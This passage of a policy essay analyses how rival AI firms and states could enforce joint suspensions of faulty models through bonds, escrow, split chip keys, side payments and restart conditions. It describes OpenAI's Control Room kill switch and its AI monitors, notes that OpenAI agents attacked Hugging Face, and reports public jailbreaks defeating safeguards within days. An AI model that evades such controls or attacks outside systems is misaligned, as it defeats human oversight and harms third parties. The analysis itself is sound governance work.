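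Testers also make mistakes. Suppose an honest firm has a 5% chance of losing its bond because the tester misreads its logs. Honesty now costs Alder 0.05*B* on average, and the bond must satisfy

−0.05*B* ≥ 2 − 0.4*B*, so *B* ≥ 2 ÷ (0.4 − 0.05) ≈ 5.71.

The bond rises to about $5.7 billion, and an honest firm expects to lose about $0.29 billion of it to testers' mistakes. The table gives the figures for better and worse testers.

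| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of punishing an honest firm | Smallest bond ($ billion) | Average cost of being honest ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 5.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 40.0 | 2.0 |

The top row is roughly what the firms could expect for a public service, and the bottom row is closer to what they could expect if a few engineers used the model on a few hundred chips. In the bottom row, an honest firm expects to lose as much as a cheat would gain, so it would sign only if the joint suspension were worth more than $2 billion to it. A bigger bond can make up for a tester that misses a lot of cheating, but not for one that barely distinguishes cheats from honest firms.

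Like a threshold pledge, a bond has to be in place before anyone finds a fault, so Alder's money would be tied up all year. If Alder could earn 6 percentage points more by investing in its own business than the escrow account paid, locking up $5.7 billion would cost it about $340 million a year.

A leading company could plausibly gain $2 billion by cheating. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every three weeks in the first half of 2026. The corresponding bond would be about a third of its revenue for those six months, which a company worth close to $1 trillion could probably raise. A start-up couldn't, so the agreement would have to base each firm's bond on what that firm could gain by cheating.

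Pledging shares instead of cash would be cheaper, but the shares would lose value as soon as the public learned that the company had cheated. American coal regulators have had a similar problem. Since 1977, federal law has required mining companies to post a bond that pays for restoring the land if the companies don't. Some states let large companies rely on their own financial strength instead of setting money aside. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, Wyoming settled for a priority claim to $61 million in place of the $411 million that Alpha had guaranteed this way.

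### Who holds the money and who gets it

Holding a bond is easier than establishing whether it should be forfeited. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, already hold hundreds of billions of dollars in deposits and can seize a member's deposit within hours if the member fails to pay. But a clearing house can check for itself whether a payment has arrived, while a bank holding Alder's bond would have to rely on the tester to say whether Alder had cheated.

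If the forfeited money went to Birch, Birch could make $5.7 billion from a successful accusation and would have a strong motive to bring a false one. Giving the money to the tester would be worse. A fund for victims of cyberattacks fits Williamson's advice better, since neither Birch nor the tester would gain from a forfeit. Birch might still deserve compensation for customers it lost to a cheating rival, so the money could cover Birch's documented losses first and the rest could go to the fund.

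American contract law is an obstacle to a purely private bond. Courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty, meaning a clause that makes one party pay far more than the other lost. Alder's bond has to be much larger than the gain from cheating because the tester would miss most cheating, so a judge might well see it as a penalty. A law requiring the bond, as with coal mines, would avoid this problem. It would also help with antitrust, because Felstead says a private penalty for defecting would be part of the proof of an illegal agreement.

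No company is publicly known to have put up such a bond for its existing promises to stop. OpenAI's commitment to halt development at its critical risk level is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) points out. Breaking it could hurt the company's reputation but would not automatically cost it money.

### Whether a state would ever pay

A government can raise $5.7 billion much more easily than a company can, so the threat of losing it would deter a government less. The United States spends that much on defence in little more than two days. A government that expected secret use of its best model to decide a war would gladly forfeit the money. The bond would also have to be held somewhere the government couldn't take it back.

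Hostile states have used escrow before. In January 1981, the United States and Iran agreed on terms for the release of 52 Americans held in Iran, but neither wanted to go first. The United States transferred almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria had confirmed that the Americans had left Iran, the bank began paying out the money.

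The same settlement included an arrangement much like a bond. Iran put $1 billion into an account in the Netherlands, from which a tribunal in The Hague could pay American claims, and promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. It did so until 1992, then let the balance drop, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had broken its obligation. A state will evidently let outsiders spend its money for some years if it wants the rest of the deal. But Iran was paying old debts, and losing the money did not affect its security.

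China would probably be warier of keeping money abroad now. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The freeze showed that a state can lose control of money it holds abroad, but it also gave other states a reason not to hold much there.

### Licences, chips and shared keys

The parties could put other things in escrow. Alder could sign an irrevocable instruction telling its cloud providers to cut off the model as soon as the tester reported a fault. A government could issue operating licences that lapsed if a firm cheated, though the United States has no general licence for running an AI model. Alder could keep 50,000 of its chips in a neutral country that had the right to seize them. Chips make poor collateral, though, because any holder would want to keep them and they lose value as better ones arrive.

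The most ambitious version is to have outside parties share the keys that authorise AI chips to run. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine agreements in which AI chips automatically enforce rules that the parties have approved with digital signatures. Such a chip could require a new permit every day and stop when the permit expired. If several outside parties had to sign each permit, they could stop a data centre by withholding their signatures.

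The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a key so that no single holder can use it. If the secret is 7, for example, the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis at 7, and three people can each be given one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on it. Any two of them can draw the line and find where it crosses the axis. One person can't, because lines of every slope pass through any one point. Real systems use very large numbers and a special form of arithmetic, and can use curves instead of a line so that more people have to cooperate.

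The number of signatures required determines whether the bigger danger is a wrongful shutdown or a dangerous model that stays on. Suppose each of five key holders has a 10% chance in a given year of coming under the control of somebody who bribes, threatens or hacks them.

| Signatures needed to keep the chips running | Chance that captured holders could force a shutdown | Chance that captured holders could keep the chips running |
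|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

The calculation that makes three of five look best assumes that an attacker has to capture each holder separately, but a government could coerce every holder in its territory at once. If two holders were American, two Chinese and one Swiss, the Swiss holder would decide every dispute between the American and Chinese governments. If each government had a veto instead, each could shut down the other's data centres in a crisis, which neither army would accept.

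Honest key holders can fail too. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, needs at least three trusted people at each ceremony where it uses the system's master key. In February 2020, it postponed a ceremony because a safe wouldn't open. The internet was unaffected because the existing signatures were still valid. Permits for AI chips would likewise have to last long enough to cover such delays, but a permit that is valid for a week could delay a suspension by a week.

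Dividing a key is established technology, but AI chips that can be reliably controlled by one are still at the design stage. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also warned that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research.

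### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI already uses a faster trigger internally. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the jobs in which the company's researchers run a model, and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). AI monitors check the reasoning and actions of a model in training. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves, depending on the risk. To stop a job, they send its number to Control Room, and the servers reject the job's next request to run the model.

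The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers reject all requests until it is working again.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its frontier models, including some models already running inside the company. It does not cover the services OpenAI sells to customers, which have separate takedown procedures. OpenAI had already paused code-executing runs of frontier models in its research clusters after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

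Alder and Birch could copy this design by having their servers answer a request only if both the firm and the tester had recently given permission. The tester could then suspend a service in under a minute, although it would have to make sure that no servers bypassed the check. The argument beforehand would take much longer than the suspension itself, as in June, when it went on for hours.

### What embedded evaluators may do

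Evaluators now working inside AI companies are the outsiders closest to holding such a trigger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six staff have Anthropic equipment and see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information. It also decides what belongs in those categories.

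These terms improve on an earlier arrangement, under which Anthropic had the right to block METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) entirely, though it removed nothing. Redaction can still be extensive. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence behind them. This might be enough for a suspension, because Birch would only need to know whether Alder's model was off.

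OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer of access but gives its evaluators less freedom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed in November but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. One of the four groups, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction on publishing would be awkward in a suspension, where an engineer's remark might be the only evidence that the model was still running.

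None of these arrangements is known to let an evaluator stop a model. In Amodei's original proposal, evaluators verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those regulators can also close a bank. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, a day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion.

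Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees. Both complaints are fair, but a bond could give an evaluator more leverage. If Alder had to forfeit $5.7 billion for expelling the tester or refusing to show it a log, the tester would have considerable power even without control of an off switch.

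### Other candidates

People inside the companies also have some power to stop deployment. Fortune (2025) describes a four-person OpenAI panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of new systems it considers unsafe. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), says the company will slow or stop deploying systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rival has little reason to rely on any of these, because insiders share the company's interest in continuing to operate.

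| Possible trigger holder | What it can observe | What it can report | Whether it can halt a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Its findings, with redactions | No |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Selected models, data and records | Their findings, with redactions | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies let it test | Its test results | No |
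| US Commerce Department | What companies and informants tell it | Whatever it chooses | Yes, using export rules in a way no court has reviewed |
| European Commission | Documents and models it demands under the EU's AI Act | Its decisions | Yes, within the EU |
| A national court | Evidence from the parties | Its rulings | Yes, within its jurisdiction |
| An international AI inspectorate | Nothing, since none exists | – | – |

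Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can tell a company to withdraw a model from the European market and fine the company for refusing, but the Commission can't stop the company from offering the same model in the United States.

A court can order a company to stop within a day or so, but somebody has to sue first, and the judge may know little about AI. To discourage false alarms, American courts normally require a party that wants an emergency order to post security, which compensates the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. Birch could likewise post a bond whenever it asks the tester to declare a fault in Alder's model.

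An international inspectorate would be the most natural choice for an agreement between the United States and China, but the existing model is discouraging. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations to the UN Security Council. It can't shut down a reactor, and either country can veto action by the Council.

Any tester with the power to halt a model would need legal protection as well as supervision. If it wrongly shut down a service that earned $90 million a day, the operator's lawsuit could bankrupt the tester, and fear of that might stop it from acting on a real fault. Complete immunity would make it careless. Alder and Birch could instead let the tester halt their models for up to three days on its own, and require a second body, such as a court, to approve anything longer. A captured or mistaken tester could then interrupt each firm's service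 for at most three days, unless it raised repeated false alarms.

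## Paying rivals and users to accept a suspension

A bond gives signatories a reason to keep an agreement, but a party that would lose from the suspension even if everyone complied needs another reason to sign. It may want a side payment, which is compensation that leaves it no worse off for suspending.

### When a payment can close the gap

Suppose a 30-day joint suspension would save Alder $14 million in lawsuits and damage to its reputation but cost it $6 million in sales, a net gain of $8 million. Birch would save only $5 million and lose $9 million, a net loss of $4 million, so it refuses. Because Alder's gain exceeds Birch's loss, any payment from Alder to Birch of more than $4 million and less than $8 million would leave both better off. With a payment of $6 million, each would gain $2 million.

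If Birch stood to lose $14 million, no payment between the two firms would work, because Birch would want at least $9 million and the suspension is worth only $8 million to Alder. Others might still want the suspension, such as a hospital that would escape a cyberattack, and a government could pay on their behalf.

Alder can't easily check what Birch would lose. Suppose the firms agree to split the apparent gain evenly, and Alder has to rely on Birch's own figure.

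| Loss that Birch claims ($ million) | Payment ($ million) | Birch's real gain ($ million) | Alder's gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (the truth) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 14 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Birch gains by exaggerating until it exaggerates too much, and then both firms lose the deal.

Alder's suspicion can also prevent a deal when Birch is honest. Suppose Alder can make only one offer and thinks Birch's loss is equally likely to be $9 million or $12 million. Birch would accept just over $7 million in either case, but Alder would then gain less than $1 million. If Alder offers just over $4 million, Birch will accept only if its loss is $9 million, so Alder gains almost $4 million half the time, or almost $2 million on average. Alder therefore makes the lower offer. If Birch's loss is $12 million, it refuses, although both firms could have gained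 from a higher offer. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side has private information and might not gain from a deal, no voluntary bargaining procedure can always avoid such failures unless an outsider adds money.

The firms could base the payment on audited sales from the previous quarter. They could also declare their expected losses a year ahead and pay a premium on the amount declared. If the chance of a suspension that year is 5% and the premium is 5%, claiming an extra $1 million costs Birch $50,000 and brings in $50,000 on average, so Birch gains nothing by exaggerating. Alder could contribute a fixed sum that doesn't rise with Birch's claim. The premium works less well if Birch privately knows that its model is likely to fail.

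### Buying a rival's consent

Alder is the natural payer because it gains most, but paying Birch directly would be legally dangerous. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug company may violate antitrust law by paying a rival to keep a cheaper version off the market. A payment to keep Birch's model off the market would look similar. A government could instead pay Birch, either from its own funds or from a levy on all the leading AI companies.

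Whoever pays would also have to decide which firms deserve the money. Fully compensating a firm for suspending a faulty model would weaken its incentive to find faults before release. A firm that suspends a sound model only to get its rival to suspend a faulty one has a much better claim to compensation.

Between governments, the closest existing idea is benefit sharing, which means helping other countries obtain the economic and social gains from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that a leading country could share. Each would work differently as payment for a suspension.

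| What the country shares | Examples | Difficulty during a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Chips, data, trained staff | The recipient could use them to catch up or to run a hidden copy |
| Access to AI systems | Free or cheap use of a model | The model may be the one that is switched off |
| Money | Part of companies' profits or of tax revenue | The recipient has to trust that later payments will arrive |

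A credible promise of money could make a trailing country less inclined to race, because it would be less badly off if it lost. Sharing technology could have the opposite effect because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, it might bring that country close enough to think it could win. Sharing access to older models, which stay on during a narrow suspension, would carry less of that risk than sharing chips.

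Most benefit-sharing proposals target poorer countries. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries. These countries have no leading model to suspend, but they could lose a service they rely on. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans on such benefits and then loses them may end up more vulnerable than it was before.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also describes benefit sharing as a way to attract countries that are not at the frontier. One plan it reviews adds a penalty for countries that don't meet an international body's safety standards. The body would certify those that did, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the others. A country that hosted Cedar's servers while Alder and Birch were suspended could then lose some of that trade.

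The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues can offer its members access to AI infrastructure partly because it leaves existing models running. They acknowledge that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control how models are used. Access to the infrastructure would then be a less attractive reward.

### What customers are owed

Suppose a hospital pays Alder $3,000 a month for the model that checks its prescriptions. If Alder suspends the model for a week, a fair refund is $700, but the hospital may have to spend $40,000 on extra pharmacists. Refunds from the operator are simple, but they cover only the price of the service, so the customer still bears most of the loss.

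Contracts often don't protect customers from a suspension. Walter (2026) warns in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* that a company may have little protection if its AI provider changes or withdraws a product. He recommends negotiating for notice, continued access to the old version for a period, and a way to export data. None of these would help much in an emergency. In June, for example, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within five hours of the government's letter.

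Insurance could cover more of the loss. Ordinary business-interruption policies usually require physical damage, and cyber policies often exclude losses caused by government orders, so a suspension would probably need its own policy. But all the insurer's customers would claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 200 hospitals for $40,000 each and expects a suspension once in 20 years. A fair premium is $2,000 per hospital, which brings in $400,000 a year. A suspension in the second year would cost the insurer $8 million. Terrorism insurers faced a similar problem. Many stopped offering coverage after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' largest losses.

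A hospital that is paid to accept a suspension still needs a way to check prescriptions, so it may be better to spend some of the money in advance on a substitute. The US General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has a clause that gives buyers notice of a change of model, access to the successor and a chance to test it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy it. The clause, which took effect on October 19, covers replacement rather than suspension, but a hospital could use similar terms to test a fallback model before it needed one. Alder could pay for the tests, or a government could do so for essential services.

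Some of those services already depend on AI. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* reports that around half of England's National Health Service trusts have AI tools that help radiologists read chest X-rays, and that 86% of British financial firms surveyed use AI, for instance to detect fraud. The article is about what would happen if a provider ran out of money. A suspension would interrupt only tools built on the affected model, but few hospitals may know which of their tools use it.

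### Staff and investors

A training pause can leave researchers without their usual work. A suspension hurts salespeople on commission more, since engineers will be busy repairing the model. In either case, staff who own shares may lose far more from a fall in the company's value than from a few weeks of disruption.

The company would normally pay them from its own reserves. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, though customers would have kept their existing models. During the pandemic, the British government paid 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. That would cover about a tenth of a $400,000 salary at Anthropic, and taxpayers would be unlikely to pay the rest.

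Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing British staff on its payroll for up to a year so that they couldn't join a competitor. Alder could similarly pay its engineers a bonus for staying through a suspension, to keep Cedar from hiring them. If it paid the bonus only after the tester confirmed that the model had stayed off, the engineers would have a reason to object to a secret restart, but also a reason to keep quiet if one happened.

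Investors have a weaker claim, because they accepted the risk when they bought their shares. American law might not help them either. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. An AI company's investors could argue that their case is different, but a 30-day suspension is much shorter.

Investors would find a training pause easier to accept than a suspension. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would slow research while revenue continued. Raising the figure to 100% would amount to a pause in development. A suspension removes some of that revenue, but the company could use the idle chips to run older models. A government could also rent the chips for safety research and publish the results. The company would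 earn something, and the public would get more for its money than if the chips sat idle, but the suspension would be harder to verify with the chips still running.

### The ozone fund

The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. China and India used little of the gases the protocol controls, but their use was growing, and they didn't want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the protocol's members set up the fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries have since contributed about $5 billion, and the world has phased out nearly all the controlled gases.

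The fund dealt with exaggerated claims by capping payments in many industries. For example, makers of household refrigerators could get no more than $13.76 for each kilogram of gas they stopped using. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves payments.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund often pays in instalments. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million over about ten years to end its production of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting gases. China got each year's money after outside checks on the previous year's production, and would have lost some of it for exceeding the limits. China stopped ordinary CFC production in 2007, more than two years early. The money went toward dismantling factories and buying new equipment, which made restarting production expensive, but some producers in eastern China later made CFC-11 illegally. A suspended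 AI model is much easier to restart, so a payer has to keep checking after the last instalment.

### Oil for a nuclear freeze

In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under international inspection. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and it would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was built. The consortium aimed to finish by 2003. The reactors would cost an estimated $4.6 billion, and South Korea and Japan would pay most of it. The United States spent about $400 million, mainly on oil.

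Both sides fell short of their commitments. Oil shipments sometimes arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for them, and workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. That October, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and had its old reactor running again by February. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

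The instalments limited what the United States could lose, since it could stop the oil at any time. But the reactors, which North Korea wanted most, were due last and kept being delayed. North Korea could reverse its side of the bargain just as easily, and it ended the freeze within weeks of the oil stopping. By then the freeze had halted plutonium production for eight years. Two larger reactors that North Korea had been building, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, decayed so badly that it never finished them.

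A payment for suspending an AI system has to keep pace with the loss the suspension causes. Suppose Alder pays Birch its $6 million in daily instalments of $200,000, but Birch loses $200,000 a day for the first 15 days and $400,000 a day after that, as customers give up waiting. Birch's $5 million saving is spread evenly over the month, so from day 16 the payment and the saving together come to about $367,000 a day, which is less than Birch is losing.

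| Period | Birch's gain with equal instalments ($ million) | Birch's gain if instalments rise from $100,000 to $300,000 a day ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–15 | +2.5 | +1 |
| Days 16–30 | −0.5 | +1 |

If the $6 million is paid in equal instalments, Birch does best by taking the money for 15 days and then restarting. Paying the same total in rising instalments gives it a reason to stay suspended until the end.

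### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid $3.6 billion over 13 years, half of what the oil would earn. The United Nations Development Programme agreed to run the fund. By August 2013, the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the total, and Correa cancelled the offer. Drilling began in 2016.

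Every country would have benefited from lower carbon emissions whether or not it paid, so each had a reason to let others pay. Unlike a threshold pledge, the offer gave donors no assurance that others would contribute. Donors also had to trust every future government of Ecuador not to drill. Ecuador offered certificates promising a refund if it drilled, but a country short of money might be unable to honour them. Correa weakened the promise further by openly preparing to drill if the money didn't come.

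A permanent promise is hard to pay for because the temptation to break it never ends. Alder would be paying Birch for only a 30-day suspension, and could pay for each day after it had passed. In 2023, Ecuadorians voted by about 59% to 41% to stop oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, without any payment from abroad, though the government has been slow to close the wells.

### Whether payment invites threats

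If governments pay companies to switch off dangerous models, a company might launch one, or threaten to, in order to get paid. Germany's development minister refused to contribute to the Yasuní fund partly because he feared that other oil producers would demand money too.

Paying people to reduce a harm can lead them to produce more of it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produced as waste. The credits were worth many times the cost of destroying the gas. Some factories produced more of the gas while they could earn credits and less when they couldn't.

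The Multilateral Fund avoided much of this problem by paying costs instead of a market price and by refusing to pay for converting factories built after July 25, 1995. An AI agreement could likewise compensate only for models that had paying customers before it was signed, and only for audited losses. The tester would decide when a suspension was necessary, so a company couldn't claim money just by announcing that its model was dangerous.

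These rules would be harder to apply to a government, which could threaten to deploy a military system that nobody could audit. Refusing to pay might then be the only way to discourage further threats.

### Paying an adversary in public

Few politicians want to defend sending money to a rival. Many of the Republicans who won control of Congress less than three weeks after the Agreed Framework regarded the deal as appeasement. In 2016 the United States paid Iran $1.7 billion to settle an old legal claim. The first $400 million arrived in cash as Iran released American prisoners, and critics called it a ransom. Dennis and colleagues expect that sharing benefits with competing states would be politically harder and riskier for security than sharing them with others.

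Leaders have sometimes hidden their concessions to rivals. In 1962, John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba. But Congress couldn't secretly approve billions of dollars for China, and a publicly traded company would have to disclose a large payment to a competitor.

Payment in kind is easier to defend. The United States already shares data on objects in orbit with other countries, including China, to prevent collisions. It could similarly give China the fix for a flaw that both countries' AI systems share. Doing so would cost little and protect Americans from attacks that used Chinese models. The fix might reveal how to exploit the flaw, though, so both countries would have to install it quickly.

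The better argument is that the payer benefits. Alder pays Birch $6 million for something worth $8 million. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, answer a similar complaint about concessions to adversaries with an example from the Cold War. The United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces, for its own safety, to keep the peace rather than to win a war.

### A promise to share later

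A government with little to offer today might promise its rival a share of the wealth that AI will produce. The promise could be worthless if AI also makes that government so powerful that nobody can hold it to its word.

Patell and Guest study a related promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They describe two difficulties that would also affect a promise to share wealth. First, a penalty that seems large now may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, a government that is sincere today may change its aims or lose office before the time comes to keep its promise.

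In their model, a dominant country would gain *V* by breaking its promise and incur a penalty of *m* only if it did so. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 100 and *m* is 30, it still gains 70 by breaking the promise. Spending the 30 in advance to show good intentions doesn't help. The country then ends up with 70 if it breaks the promise and −30 if it keeps it, so it still gains 100 by breaking it.

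The same applies to payments that a country must keep making whatever it does, which Patell and Guest call instalment costs. Alder's daily payments to Birch are different because they stop if Birch restarts.

A costly promise may not reveal a country's intentions either. An aggressive government would also pay to look peaceful, to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable.

Patell and Guest think a bond is among the more promising remedies, but it would have to be enormous, and a dominant country might take it back by force. They suggest increasing the bond as the country grows richer, or using prized historical artefacts as the bond, since AI can't make more of them. Shares in AI companies would also gain value as the companies succeeded, although a dominant government could cancel foreigners' shares.

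The outlook is better if the rival isn't sure that AI will let anyone dominate, or that the United States would abuse such power. If the rival also expects to catch up, the promise has to hold only until then. Patell and Guest think a rival with such doubts is more realistic than one that is certain of both. They also warn that if the United States can make binding promises, it could face pressure to make unreasonable ones.

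A short suspension mostly avoids the problem of having to trust promises of future payment, provided that compensation is prompt. If Washington paid Beijing every day, and Beijing could restart its models on the first day a payment didn't arrive, Beijing wouldn't need to trust Washington's promises about the 2030s.

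## When suspended systems may restart

Beijing could accept daily payments because it could restart its models as soon as the money stopped. But if either government could restart whenever it liked, the suspension would last only until one of them changed its mind, and neither would sign an agreement that never let it restart. The parties therefore need a resumption condition, which must be met before suspended systems may run again, and a rule for leaving early.

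Alder and Birch's condition for restarting is fairly easy to write because they suspend their systems over a single fault that they can repair. A general agreement to hold back AI has no such obvious end point.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when the NATO countries and China should raise a hypothetical cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The agreement would limit only development, and existing models would stay in service, but its members would still have to work out how to release each other from the limit.

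### How treaties let their members leave

Finke surveyed treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None defines when its purpose has been met and it can lapse. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave.

| Treaty | Intended duration | Notice required to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, with no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
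| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extending it | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, changed its mind, and withdrew in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
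| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | It expired in 2009 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year | Nobody has left, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |

Most of the arms treaties allow a member to leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member decides for itself whether this has happened, so the rule mainly requires it to give a reason. Other governments can reject the reason, and many still don't accept that North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

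### Grading the ways out

Finke proposes four criteria for a good condition. It should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it. Everyone should be able to verify whether it has been met. It should leave governments enough sovereignty to change course if their view of AI changes. And it helps if earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

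| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Low or medium |
| A fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Individual withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Expert consensus or technical milestones | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
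| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke gives expert consensus and technical milestones a single shared grade. Finke rates the precedent for having no restart condition as low in the discussion but medium in the summary.

An agreement with no condition could still end. Under the general law of treaties, members can end a treaty if they all consent, and a member may be able to leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the second rule might apply if a country outside the agreement came close to building better AI than the members had. Unanimous consent would be reasonable evidence that the danger had passed, but a single member could keep the limits in place long after that by refusing.

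A fixed term is the easiest condition to verify, because only the date has to be checked. But the term expires whether or not the danger has passed. Companies that expect the limits to lapse will spend the last months preparing to restart their systems, and will know exactly when to lobby against renewal.

Expert consensus is a more accurate guide to when systems may restart. Members could appoint a council of AI safety researchers and relax the limits when it approved. The council might compare the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might hesitate to sign because they could disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept.

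The council's task would be narrower if members gave it a list of technical milestones to check. One could be a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, and another could be a full account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers. Nobody can yet provide either for a leading model.

Resistance to jailbreaks, a third possible milestone, is directly relevant to a suspended service. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten forbidden questions. When the developer opened a challenge to the public, several people defeated the safeguards completely within five days. If Alder's repaired model had to withstand 3,000 hours of testing before restarting, a thousand determined attackers would match that total in the first three hours after the restart.

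Existing models keep running under Finke's agreement, so incidents are some guide to whether its limits should be lifted, although somebody who wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents on purpose. Incidents are no guide to whether a suspension should end, because a model that is switched off doesn't cause any.

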